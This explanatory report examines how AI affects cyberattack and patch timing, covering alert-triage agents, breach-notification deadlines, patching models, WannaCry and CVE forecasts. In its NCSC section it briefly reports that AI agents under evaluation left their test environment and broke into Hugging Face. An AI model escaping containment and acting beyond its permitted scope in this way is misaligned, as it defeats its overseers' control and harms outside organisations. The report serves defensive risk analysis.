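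Tsegai and colleagues measured how often an AI agent misses signs of an attack when it reviews security alerts. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a company network under attack and took 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. The agent received one alert at a time, could search the surrounding logs, and had to close the alert or pass it on. They tried five common ways of organising the agent's reasoning. Each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

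The agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing was wrong. When their searches found no records, four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking an agent to check its own work made the results worse. In one approach, self-checking corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges. The system needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to an analyst. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed on 18.4% of all alerts. Since 18% of all alerts were real, few of those it passed on can have been false alarms.

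Both results depend heavily on the test data. Two detection rules, both triggered by errors on a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Someone who knew this could have forwarded every alert from those two rules and missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts, without using AI. In a real company, harmless web errors are common, so this shortcut wouldn't work. Missing 40% of the alerts also doesn't mean missing 40% of intrusions, because all 225 came from one attack and a skilled analyst might have discovered it from a single alert.

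*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports the same weakness in a separate experiment. A language model examined alerts in a simulated network, where 65 of the 114 scored alerts came from real attacks. It was good at dismissing false alarms but often dismissed alerts from real attacks too. This was partly due to the set-up, because the model saw at most 25 of the events behind each alert. For at least six of the 65 alerts from real attacks, those events included nothing from the attack.

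What counts as suspicious also varies between organisations and changes over time. *REFINE* (2026) identifies this as the main reason language models still fall short in practice. Its system keeps learning from analysts' decisions, but accepts a new version only if that version catches every high-risk alert in a set of past cases. Putting high-risk alerts first is sensible, though a version that passes this test may still miss new attacks.

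An AI that reads alerts immediately can still slow detection if it wrongly closes too many of them. As a rough example, if a company's analysts reach each alert after two days and never misjudge one, but the company hears about any intruder the AI misses from an outsider after 25 days, the AI shortens the average delay only if it misses fewer than 8% of intrusions (2 ÷ 25). The true threshold is probably higher, because real analysts also make mistakes and most intrusions set off several alerts. An AI that only moves suspicious alerts to the front of the queue avoids most of the risk, because people still read the rest.

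### When the legal clocks start

Breach notification laws set deadlines that start when an organisation learns of a breach. The table gives the main EU rules and two examples from the United States, where every state has its own law. Many states require notice without unreasonable delay rather than within a set number of days.

| Law | Who must hear | Clock starts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Regulator | Organisation becomes aware of the breach | 72 hours, where feasible |
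| GDPR | People at high risk | The same | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Authorities | Manufacturer learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product | Warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 |
| Colorado | Residents whose data is affected | Organisation determines that a breach occurred | 30 days |
| Texas | Residents whose data is affected | Organisation determines that a breach occurred | 60 days |

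A company that takes 183 days to identify a breach, the average IBM reports, and tells the regulator within the next 72 hours has met the GDPR deadline, even though the regulator learns of the breach half a year after it began. Shorter deadlines would therefore do little to reduce the longest delay, which is detection, and could give companies a reason to put off deciding that a breach has taken place.

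The reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act have applied only since 11 September 2026. They cover the maker of a product, not the organisation breached through it. The maker must report a flaw once it has reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it, so a flaw that nobody has attacked yet is generally exempt. The maker must also submit a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. Mayoral-Vilches predicts that this schedule may prove too slow for automated attacks. The PaperCut campaign supports that concern. It went from the first known victim to mass attack in about 14 hours, so a maker that learned of the first break-in at once and used its full 24 hours would have reported after the attacker had hit dozens of organisations.

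### From breach to warning

IBM's and Mandiant's yearly figures cover periods that end before victims are notified, so the delay in telling them is easier to see in single cases. Equifax shut its intruders out 78 days after their attack began and told the public 39 days later, on 7 September 2017. Even if Equifax had needed only one day to work out whose records were stolen, the public would have learned of the breach 79 days after the attack began.

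AI could speed up the reading and writing involved in notifying victims. Intruders often take a mass of emails, scans and spreadsheets, and somebody has to find every person named in them, then an address for each. Language models are well suited to this work, and could also draft and translate notices or compare the rules of 50 states. That would save work for the company's lawyers, but notification is a modest part of the cost of a breach. IBM estimated in 2025 that it accounted for $0.39 million of an average $4.44 million per breach, compared with $1.47 million for detection and escalation.

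Missing evidence is a harder limit, because no model can recover logs that no longer exist. Mandiant found that intruders who used a hidden access tool called BRICKSTORM stayed for 393 days on average, while many companies keep logs for only 90. In an average case, the records of the first ten months would be gone by the time anyone looked. Some intruders also delete logs on purpose. A company that can't show what an intruder took may have to assume the worst and warn everyone, which can be quicker than a full investigation but alarms people who lost nothing. Police can also ask companies to delay warnings while they investigate, as many US state laws allow.

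The remaining delay comes from the people who receive the warning, many of whom do nothing. In 2020, Sruti Bhagavatula, Lujo Bauer and Apu Kapadia reported on the passwords that 249 volunteers used on their home computers. Of the 63 who had accounts with companies that announced breaches, only a third changed their password there, and only 13% did so within three months. Organisations are often slow too. When Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of exposed keys, about half of the keys were still exposed two weeks later.

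Even people who read a warning promptly will often be too late to prevent the first misuse, since thieves tried the FTC's invented identities within nine minutes of the second posting. A later warning can still help, because two of the five intruders in Wardle's experiment logged in nearly four weeks after the leak. Changing the password in the first week would have kept them out. Companies can save the most time by acting without waiting for the customer, for instance by cancelling stolen passwords and blocking payment cards, though only the customer can change a password reused elsewhere.

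## How the timing of attacks and patches affects total harm

Earlier attacks do more harm only if they reach machines that nobody has patched yet. The extra harm depends on how fast patches spread and how many attackers there are. A simple model covers the speed of patching, and the cases it gets wrong show how much the number of attackers matters.

### The model

Suppose a vendor releases a patch on day 0, and the share of machines without it halves every *h* days. If *h* is 30, half the machines are unpatched after 30 days and a quarter after 60. This is roughly in line with measured speeds, since silent updates reached half of vulnerable machines in 27 days and Verizon's median for organisations was 43. Attacks begin on day *T*, counted from the patch as in Mandiant's series, and from then on every unpatched machine is open to attack. Adding up the unpatched share over all the days from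 *T* onwards gives the average unprotected period per machine:

- if *T* is zero or more: (h ÷ ln 2) × 2^(−T/h)
- if *T* is negative: (h ÷ ln 2) + the number of days by which attacks came before the patch

With *h* = 30, the average machine goes 43.3 days without the patch (*h* ÷ ln 2). The share of machines still unpatched when attacks start is 2^(−*T*/*h*). If attacks start before the patch exists, every machine is also exposed to attack for the days until the patch is released.

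The table uses Mandiant's means for *T*.

| First attack | Unpatched share halves every 30 days | Every 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days after the patch (2018–19) | 10.1 days | 1.2 days |
| 5 days after the patch (2023) | 38.6 days | 17.2 days |
| 7 days before the patch (2025) | 50.3 days | 28.6 days |

At the slower patching speed, the unprotected period grows by about 40 days from the top row to the bottom, and 28.5 of those days come before *T* reaches 5, so most of the increase had happened by 2023. A further fall in *T* would still do harm, because each day that attacks move further ahead of the patch adds a full unprotected day for every machine. But patching twice as fast shortens the period by 21.6 days, enough to offset attacks starting another three weeks earlier. To get the same reduction by slowing attackers, defenders would have to delay the first attack from a week before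 the patch to about 18 days after it.

Putting a mean into the formula exaggerates the change, because real flaws don't all have the mean delay. The ten invented flaws that showed how a mean can mislead also had a mean of 63 days in the first year and −7 in the later one. If the unprotected period is calculated separately for each flaw, with *h* = 30, the average roughly doubles, from 30.4 days to 60.5, whereas the period in the table grows fivefold. Nearly all of the increase comes from the one zero-day that investigators traced back 297 days.

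### Few victims before disclosure, many after

The model counts a day on which one spy uses a flaw the same as a day on which thousands of criminals do. Real attacks vary widely in scale. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) searched records from 11 million Windows computers for files that exploited known flaws, then checked whether any of those files had appeared before the flaw became public. They found 18 zero-day flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously identified as zero-days. Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 were each used against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers.

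Bilge and Dumitras's evidence for the 100,000-fold rise in attacks after disclosure is the number of different malicious files using each flaw, which grew by 183 to 85,000 a day. Some of those files were probably the same exploit repackaged to avoid detection, though they doubt that repackaging explains so large an increase.

For mass crime, the date when mass attacks begin matters far more than the days before the patch. Suppose a spy first uses a flaw a week before the patch and criminals start using it widely on day 30. Leaving out the spy's few victims, the unprotected period is 21.6 days. If AI helps the criminals start on day 5 instead, the unprotected period rises to 38.6 days, but the time to exploitation stays at −7 days because it is measured from the first attack. PaperCut's attacker moved from the first victim to mass attack in about 14 hours, and an average of first-attack times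 would not show that change.

An attack can do serious harm even if it has few victims. The Stuxnet worm of 2010, for example, used four zero-days to attack industrial control systems. In attacks like this, the main danger comes during the long period when the vulnerabilities are still secret.

### WannaCry

An attack can do a lot of damage even when defenders have had plenty of time to patch. On 14 March 2017, Microsoft published a patch for the flaw that WannaCry later exploited, according to BTW Media's *NHS England and WannaCry*. WannaCry began spreading 59 days later, on 12 May. With *h* = 30, about 26% of machines would still have been unpatched by then, and the average unprotected period would have been 11 days, close to the best case in the table's slower column. WannaCry still hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

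The model goes wrong here because WannaCry spread by itself, in hours rather than weeks. The damage from such an attack depends on the share of machines still unpatched on the day it strikes. The 59 days between the patch and the attack did help, since about a quarter of the world's machines were still unpatched by then, compared with 89% if the attack had come on day 5. But a quarter was more than enough for the worm to spread widely.

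The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) describes the damage WannaCry did to England's National Health Service. At least 80 of its 236 hospital and other trusts were affected, and the service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. WannaCry locked machines at 34 of those trusts. The other 46 were disrupted without being infected, for instance because they shut down their email as a precaution. The damage would have been worse if a researcher had not found a way to switch WannaCry off on the evening of the attack.

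The health service's technical body had told trusts to install the patch in March and April. Most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported, so they could have been patched. The National Audit Office also found that managing firewalls properly would have protected even unpatched machines. Defenders can therefore close the window without installing a patch, a possibility the model leaves out.

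### Machines that nobody patches

If the unpatched share halved every 30 days, 90% of machines would have the patch after 100 days, but companies can take more than six months to get that far. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, found a similar pattern in how long open-source projects took to fix more than 4,000 flaws, though they did not measure how long users took to install the fixes. Very long delays were much more common than a constant half-life would produce.

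Suppose attacks start a week before the patch is released, one machine in ten never gets the patch, and the rest follow the 30-day rule. Counting through the first year after the patch, the average unprotected period is 82.5 days, compared with 50.3 if every machine followed the rule. The neglected tenth accounts for 37 of the 82.5 days. Patching the other machines twice as fast would cut the average by about 20 days, while patching the neglected tenth at the ordinary speed would cut it by 32. Finding neglected machines could therefore reduce the average more than speeding up patching on the others.

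Data on real attacks confirm that delaying updates raises the risk of compromise, and that even prompt updating doesn't stop every attack. In *Software Updates Strategies*, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) collected 350 campaigns by 86 advanced groups, mostly spies, between 2008 and 2020. They worked out which campaigns would have succeeded against companies that updated five common Windows programs on different schedules. A company that waited a month had 4.9 times the odds of being compromised of one that updated at once, and a company that waited three months had 9.1 times. These figures compare odds, not probabilities. If the immediate updater had a 20% chance of being compromised, the others would have had about 55% and 69%, so most of the added risk would have come from the first month of delay.

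Even a company that updated immediately would have been compromised by between 14% and 33% of the attacks aimed at it. Di Tizio and colleagues also found that a company could install only the 12% of updates that fixed publicly known flaws and run about the same risk as one that installed every update after the same testing delay. *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023) concludes that software updates are not the way to get more security. That goes too far, given how much the first month mattered. The better lesson is to install fewer updates, and the important ones sooner.

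Faster patching also doesn't stop attackers who get in by other means. Pesoli and colleagues note that attackers got in through exploited flaws in 20% of breaches in Verizon's 2025 report and in 33% of the cases where Mandiant could identify the method. In the model, halving the patching time cuts the unprotected period by 43%, from 50.3 days to 28.6. If break-ins through exploited flaws fell by the same proportion and no attackers switched methods, total break-ins would fall by about 9% on Verizon's figures and 14% on Mandiant's. Some attackers would switch, for example to stolen passwords, so the real benefit would be smaller.

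### More attackers

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate harm without any clock:

yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Timing mainly affects the chance of success. If AI raised each of the four factors by 20%, harm would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Murray and colleagues applied the formula to nine kinds of attack and found that the AI systems of 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven. No single factor accounted for most of the increase. Nine human experts supplied the estimates for one kind of attack, and language models playing experts supplied the rest. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

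The number of attackers can also grow while a flaw is open, as they share tools or copy one another. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this growth. Each attacker draws in others at a rate λ, and attacks once and leaves at a rate θ, so the group grows at the rate λ − θ. Defenders have to discover the flaw and then patch it, and their effective patching rate is their capacity minus the rate at which new flaws arrive. If the group of attackers grows faster than either defensive rate, the expected number of attacks per flaw is infinite, because the few flaws that stay open longest attract enormous numbers of attacks.

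Cosandal and colleagues then double the speed of both sides.

| Rate | Before | Both sides twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers drawn in (λ) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Attackers leaving (θ) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Growth of the group | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery by defenders | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Patching, after allowing for new flaws | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected attacks per flaw | 34 | No limit |

This result assumes that AI doesn't change how fast attackers finish with each flaw. If AI doubles that speed too, the group grows at 0.30, and the same formula gives about 6.6 attacks per flaw, far fewer than before. If new flaws also arrive twice as fast, the figure returns to 34. There are no data on which of these cases is closest to the truth. The infinite result also requires an endless supply of attackers. In a second version of the model, where interest in each flaw fades, the number of attacks stays finite.

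Total harm can rise even if the number of attacks per flaw stays the same. When Yun and colleagues speed up attacks, patches and the arrival of flaws equally, attackers are as likely as before to beat defenders to each flaw, but more flaws appear in the same period. They find that the number of successful attacks can grow by more than the speed-up.

### Finding flaws first

Defenders who find a flaw first can fix it before attackers use it, but attackers can then study the published patch. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build exploits from patched programs without the source code, points out that attackers keep this advantage until users install the patch.

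A rough calculation shows when finding a flaw helps defenders. Dumitraș's *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* reports that attackers used the 18 zero-days secretly for a median of eight months. In the model, that makes the unprotected period about 286 days, including the 43 after the patch. If defenders find the flaw first and attackers start attacking on day 5 after studying the patch, the period is 38.6 days. Publishing the patch then lowers the expected period as long as the chance that attackers would have found the flaw themselves is at least a seventh of the chance that they will exploit the patch. But secret attacks usually reach few machines, so for mass crime the chance that attackers would have found the flaw themselves would have to be much higher.

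The evidence from Project Glasswing is mildly encouraging. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the participating firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. Mosk estimates that access to Mythos Preview cut this share by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds. Most of that drop could come from firms disclosing more flaws, because the number exploited did not change. If a firm goes from 1,000 flaws to 2,200 and attackers exploit 14 both times, the share falls by 55% with no attack prevented. The share of flaws already under attack when disclosed fell by about 70%, a little more than the 55% in this example, so there may be some real gain. But the data end in September 2026, as the surge in AI-assisted attacks was beginning, and Mosk can't see whether users installed the patches.

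More patches can also slow patching down. In the queue that Cosandal and colleagues use, a team that can handle 100 flaws a month and receives 80 takes an average of 1.5 days to deal with each, including the wait. With 95 arriving it takes 6 days, with 99 it takes 30, and above 100 the backlog grows without end. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, adds that an overloaded team also gets worse at picking out the urgent flaws. In Faghani's simulated networks, with flaws discovered eight times as fast as usual, the risk score was 0.66 after doubling patching capacity, 0.83 after weakening the links between systems, and 0.62 after doing both. Real teams don't have to patch flaws in the order they arrive, as the queue does. Because attackers use only about one flaw in a hundred, a team that can recognise the likely ones may safely leave much of the backlog for later.

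### Who gains and who loses

Organisations differ in patching speed far more than the 15-day and 30-day cases in the first table do. In this example, one organisation updates its machines automatically and halves the share left unpatched every 5 days, while the other takes 90 days to do the same.

| First attack | Fast organisation | Slow organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days after the patch | Under 0.1 days | 79.9 days |
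| 5 days after | 3.6 days | 124.9 days |
| 7 days before | 14.2 days | 136.8 days |

Faster attacks make a larger relative difference to the fast organisation, which used to finish patching before attacks began. The slow organisation was exposed for 80 days even when attacks began nine weeks after the patch, so timing can't have kept it safe.

Murphy and Stone argue that the cost of attacking such organisations protected them. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 2% chance of bringing in $20,000, an expected return of $400. A criminal whose time and tools cost $1,000 per attempt will leave the firm alone, but one who can use an AI agent for $50 will attack.

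Large vendors are in a better position. Murphy and Stone cite a 2019 paper by Garfinkel and Dafoe, which found that extra spending by both sides favours the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high. A system has a limited number of flaws, and a defender who spends enough can find nearly all of them. Companies such as Google can spend that much, but an organisation that spends almost nothing on security never reaches the point where extra spending favours the defender.

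The main reply is that small organisations mostly run large vendors' software, so they benefit when those vendors find flaws first. Murphy and Stone accept this, and they expect AI to shift the advantage towards defenders in the long run as vendors use it to check new code before release. The benefit is greatest where the vendor also installs the update, as with cloud services and self-updating browsers. It is much smaller for software that other companies have built into their products. The 2014 Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a component that encrypts internet traffic, had a simple fix. But owners of industrial controllers and firewalls containing OpenSSL had to wait weeks for the makers to rebuild and test their products, and some makers had gone out of business.

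Another objection is that criminals have held back from small targets to avoid provoking governments, and may continue to. Murphy and Stone doubt that this restraint would last if the number of attackers grew greatly. Criminals also misjudge the damage they will do. The group behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said it had not meant to cause shortages.

An organisation that waits until attackers take an interest in it may be unable to respond in time. Murphy and Stone warn that if many organisations are attacked at once, there won't be enough security specialists to help them all, and that modernising old systems takes years. Waiting also harms people outside the organisation. WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in losses while earning its creators about $250,000, and in England patients whose appointments were cancelled bore much of the burden. Even an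 organisation that has judged its own risk correctly will therefore tend to patch more slowly than is good for everyone else.

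## What timing data can support in a forecast

Data on the time to exploitation can only partly answer the questions people usually have in mind when they quote it, such as whether somebody will attack their organisation next year or whether AI will make cybercrime more expensive for everyone.

### Three different questions

| Question | What timing data supply | What else a forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
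| How soon will attacks start? | Most of the answer, if the series keeps the same start and end events | The number of flaws at risk, and time for the late attacks to appear |
| How many attacks will succeed? | The share of machines still unpatched when attacks start | The number of attackers and attempts, the number of exposed machines, and how often an attempt works |
| How much will AI add to losses, or take away? | One input among several | Losses per break-in, and an estimate of what would have happened without AI |

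A forecast can be right about when exploitation will start without predicting how many organisations will be breached. An analyst who predicted that attackers would start exploiting PaperCut's flaws about four days after disclosure would have been right, but could not have told from that forecast that one attacker would break into 395 organisations.

The last question is the hardest because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. Suppose an insurer's payouts for cyberattacks rise from $100 million to $130 million in two years. If they would have reached $140 million without AI, because more businesses bought policies, AI reduced payouts by $10 million. If they would have reached only $110 million, AI increased them by $20 million. Mosk could estimate the effect of Mythos Preview on disclosures because some firms had the model and others didn't. Attacks have no such comparison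 group, since criminals everywhere could download GLM-5.3 on the same day.

### A forecast that failed

CVE records ought to be easier to forecast than attacks, because the data are public, complete and updated daily. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) predicts the yearly total, and says its 2025 forecast was off by only about 7.5%. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives FIRST's median forecast for 2026 as 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) reports that FIRST raised this forecast to about 66,000 in June.

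| Forecast made in | Records expected in 2026 | Total passed it by |
|---|---|---|
| February | 59,427 | Late September |
| June | about 66,000 | Late September |
| September | 96,000 | Mid-November |

Greig cites experts for the September figure. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) puts VulnCheck's count at 100,222 by 13 November and one public count at 97,664 by 14 November.

The June forecast shows best what went wrong, because its method is public. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, applied exponential smoothing to the daily counts from January 2020 to April 2026 and got 65,632 for the year. The simplest version of the method keeps a running level and moves it part of the way towards each new observation:

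new level = α × latest count + (1 − α) × old level

The method can follow a jump only after it has happened. With α = 0.3, if the monthly count jumps from 5,000 to 15,000 and stays there, the forecast is 8,000 after one month, 10,100 after two and 11,570 after three. Gamblin's version predicted 5,784 records for October, but the actual number was 16,949, nearly three times as many.

Gamblin wrote that publications through April were 46% above the February forecast, but that figure is based on a yearly total of 43,757 instead of the published median of 59,427. The 20,293 records published in the first four months were 34% of that median, so the year was roughly on schedule when the data ended, and most of the surge came later.

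The forecast depended more on the explanation for the growth than on the method. Gamblin attributed the growth almost entirely to record-keeping at two organisations. One was GitHub, which was assigning CVE identifiers to old advisories that had never had them and went from 785 records to 4,313 in the same four months of successive years. Because a backlog runs out, Gamblin expected this growth to level off and warned that the yearly total could be lower than forecast. In June, Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) instead attributed most of the rise to AI tools that search for flaws, a source of records that grows as models improve and more people use them. Both explanations fit the data through April but implied opposite trends afterwards. By November, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck was crediting AI with "a majority of what we're seeing",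 KIberblick reports.

Gamblin predicted that AI-assisted searching would matter from the second half of 2026. But the smoothing model used only past counts, so this prediction could not affect its forecast.

The wide February interval was more useful than the later single figures, though the year's total will probably fall outside it too. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 records by the end of October, so the total will exceed the interval's upper limit of 117,673 unless November and December average fewer than about 14,000 records each. Éireann Leverett, one of the forecasters, told Computer Weekly in advance that there was a 10% chance of exceeding 118,000, and a good forecaster who gives those odds should expect such a miss one time in ten.

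Extending a line through attack times carries the same risk. Mandiant's mean fell by about ten days a year between 2018 and 2025, and by about six a year after 2023. Extending those trends gives a mean of −17 or −13 days for 2026, but the growing share of n-days in Google's 2026 count would push the mean up. Both extensions assume that the causes of the fall will continue at the same strength, and nobody has established what those causes were.

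Extrapolating from a flat trend is just as unsafe. CISA's median and VulnCheck's 31-day count have held steady, but both series end before GLM-5.3 came out, so they are weak evidence that the timing will stay the same in 2027.

### Too little data on each flaw

Administrators would also like to know which flaw attackers will turn to next week, but this is hard to forecast because each flaw has such a short history. In *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tried to forecast "sightings" of individual flaws. A sighting can be published exploit code, a template for a scanning tool, a discussion on social media or a recorded attack. The models treated all of these alike, so they forecast attention to a flaw more than attacks on it.

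The first method was SARIMAX, a standard tool for economic and weather data. It predicts a series from its own recent values, its recent errors, any repeating seasonal pattern and outside variables. The outside variable here was a severity score that another model had estimated from the flaw's description. SARIMAX worked badly, producing some negative forecasts and confidence intervals that often spanned many orders of magnitude. Such methods usually need 50 to 100 observations, but Bonhomme and Dulaunoy often had 10 to 15 days of data, and most of those days had no sightings. The severity score helped little because it hardly changes after publication.

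A straight-line fit shows how a forecast can go negative, though SARIMAX is more elaborate. Suppose people report 12, 7, 4, 2 and 1 sightings of a flaw on five successive days. The best-fitting line predicts about −3 sightings for the sixth day. A curve that roughly halves each day predicts about half a sighting, which is at least possible as an average.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had more success with simple models that suit counts. Poisson regression, which predicts how many times an event will occur and can't go below zero, gave steadier results, especially on weekly totals. For flaws past their peak they used a curve that decays towards a constant:

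y(t) = a × e^(−bt) + c

They modeled flaws that were still attracting interest with an S-shaped curve that levels off. They suggest choosing between the two models by checking whether recent sightings are rising or falling.

For one flaw, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy withheld the data after 1 November 2025 and used the Poisson model to predict it. The forecast was too high. They show results for only three flaws and give no overall error rate, so the test is good evidence against SARIMAX on short series but doesn't establish how well alternatives such as the Poisson model work. They describe the Poisson results as indicating general trends, not precise predictions.

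Combining the flaws gives a longer, smoother series, and SARIMAX can forecast total numbers of vulnerabilities well. But the failure of the CVE forecasts shows that a long series helps only while the process that produces it stays the same.

### What experts predicted about AI

Experts can allow for a change that has not yet appeared in the data. In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The assessment is easier to check than most forecasts because it uses a fixed scale of phrases, in which "almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" 80 to 90% and "unlikely" 25 to 35%.

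| NCSC's judgement | Likelihood | What has happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will further shorten the time from disclosure to exploitation | Almost certain | Shorter by Mandiant's mean and VulnCheck's median, unchanged for flaws CISA lists quickly; AI's share unknown |
| AI will increase attacks on systems that lack security updates | Almost certain | A marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 |
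| AI will improve skilled groups' discovery and use of zero-days | Highly likely | At least one zero-day exploit that Google believes attackers built with AI |
| Fully automated advanced attacks, from beginning to end | Unlikely | At least one end-to-end intrusion, by AI agents under evaluation |

The reasoning behind the first two forecasts was that system owners were already racing to patch disclosed flaws before attackers exploited them, and AI would help the attackers. The forecast about the number of attacks has been more accurate than the one about speed, as the PaperCut campaign illustrates.

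The zero-day judgement also looks sound so far. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker who planned to use the AI-built exploit widely, though Google may have stopped the attack by finding the flaw first.

NCSC's judgement about full automation is harder to score. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were under evaluation at OpenAI and had left their test environment, so no criminal group had planned the intrusion. Events with a probability of 25 to 35% also happen fairly often, so one occurrence would not show that the judgement was wrong. NCSC's clearest miss was expecting that only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced attacks in the near term. By October 2026, an open-weight model that anyone could download was building working attacks on Firefox. NCSC had, however, foreseen that open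 models would lower the barrier for others.

ThaiCERT's *National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI is accelerating vulnerability discovery* (2026) reports that NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned in May 2026 of a "patch wave", a large surge of security updates as people use AI to find flaws faster. Monthly CVE records roughly tripled between April and October, so his warning was more accurate than the statistical forecast published a few weeks later.

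Forecasters disagree more about whether attackers or defenders will gain. Garrity, writing for VulnCheck after the first half of 2026, called the impact of AI-assisted discovery "real but modest", because attackers had used few AI-found flaws and early exploitation had stayed flat. Garrity thought it was too early to say whether attacks would catch up. He expected defenders to gain more than attackers from access to the strongest models.

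In November VulnCheck still put the exploited share at about 1.4%, according to KIberblick, but the total was growing fast, so the same share meant more exploited flaws. If the firm calculated the share as Garrity did, 1.4% of 100,222 records is about 1,400 newly exploited flaws. Garrity counted 495 by the end of June, so attackers would have added some 900 in four and a half months, about two and a half times the earlier monthly rate. However, the November figure may simply be the June percentage repeated. Until VulnCheck publishes its second-half count, "modest" fairly describes the evidence up to June but may not hold for the rest of the year.

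According to Lbath and colleagues, Anthropic expects defenders to gain the advantage over time. The surge in vendors' records for their own software partly supports that expectation.

The expectation depends partly on whether flaws run out. Some practitioners think the surge will end once people have searched the existing code. One older study found no clear depletion in mature software, while another found a decline in OpenBSD, an operating system, after years of audits. In 2026 the number of severe old flaws found was still rising. Preventing whole types of mistake may bring more lasting gains. Memory-safe programming languages rule out many errors in how a program handles memory, and such errors fell from 76% of flaws in Android's platform in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. That drop took six years and didn't depend on AI, so the expected change may take a long time.

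Murphy and Stone predicted that attacks on organisations that patch late and spend little on security would increase dramatically in "the near future". They think attackers will keep their advantage over these organisations until the organisations modernise, and that companies tend to raise security spending only after an attack has hurt them. The PaperCut campaign, which hit many schools, and the rise in AI-assisted attacks both fit this forecast. But the forecast gives no specific date, and without a count of attacks by the victim's size or security spending, we can't tell whether these organisations suffered most of the increase.

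The two forecasts can both be right, one for large vendors and the other for organisations that patch late. Neither Anthropic nor Murphy and Stone gave a date by which the predicted changes should be visible, so it will be hard to show that either forecast was wrong.

### Combining judgement with data

A risk model makes such expectations easier to check by breaking them into smaller estimates. Murray and colleagues estimate the factors in their harm formula in four main stages.

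1. They describe one kind of attack as a sequence of steps, taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.
2. They estimate each factor for a world with little or no use of AI, from threat reports, past cases and an expert's review.
3. They show experts how well AI performs on two security benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and ask how an AI with that score would change each factor. The experts give a range, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again.
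4. A computer draws a value for each factor from an expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The results from all the experts go into one distribution.

Pooling the results preserves disagreement that an average would hide. Suppose an attack causes $10 million of harm a year without AI. One expert thinks AI will raise this to about $12 million, and another thinks about $30 million. The pooled distribution has peaks near $12 million and $30 million, while the average is $21 million, which neither expert believes.

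Murray and colleagues found that the nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the chance of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers can be almost anything. Timing data mostly help estimate the chance of success, so even perfect data on attack times would not reduce the largest disagreements.

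The experts also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable AI systems. Language models playing the experts gave lower totals and narrower ranges than people did, especially at high levels of AI capability, so a forecaster who relied on them would be more confident without having more evidence. Once AI systems can solve every task in the benchmarks, the score stops rising and the model's estimates can't reflect further progress.

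For the total, the second stage only estimates what would happen without AI. Murray and colleagues can therefore report what their experts believe AI adds to losses, but nobody has checked those beliefs against actual losses.

### Indicators that should change a forecast

Some measurements would be more useful to a forecaster than the average time to exploitation. The last column gives the change in each that would favour attackers; the opposite change would favour defenders.

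| Indicator | Latest figure | Favours attackers if it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that reach VulnCheck's list within 31 days of the CVE record | About 200 per half-year | Up |
| Exploited flaws per month, in Google's count | 17.6 | Up |
| Organisations broken into per exploited flaw | No regular series; 395 in the PaperCut campaign | Up |
| Known exploited flaws that organisations fully patch | 26% in 2025 | Down |
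| Median time to finish patching | 43 days in 2025 | Up |
| Reports sent in bulk that maintainers fix | 5–26% | Down |
| Months by which open-weight models trail closed ones in security skills | About 4 to 8 | Down |
| Severe flaws at least ten years old reported each month | 6 to 11 times the 2025 rate | Up |
| Losses to cyberattacks per organisation | No series that isolates AI | Up |

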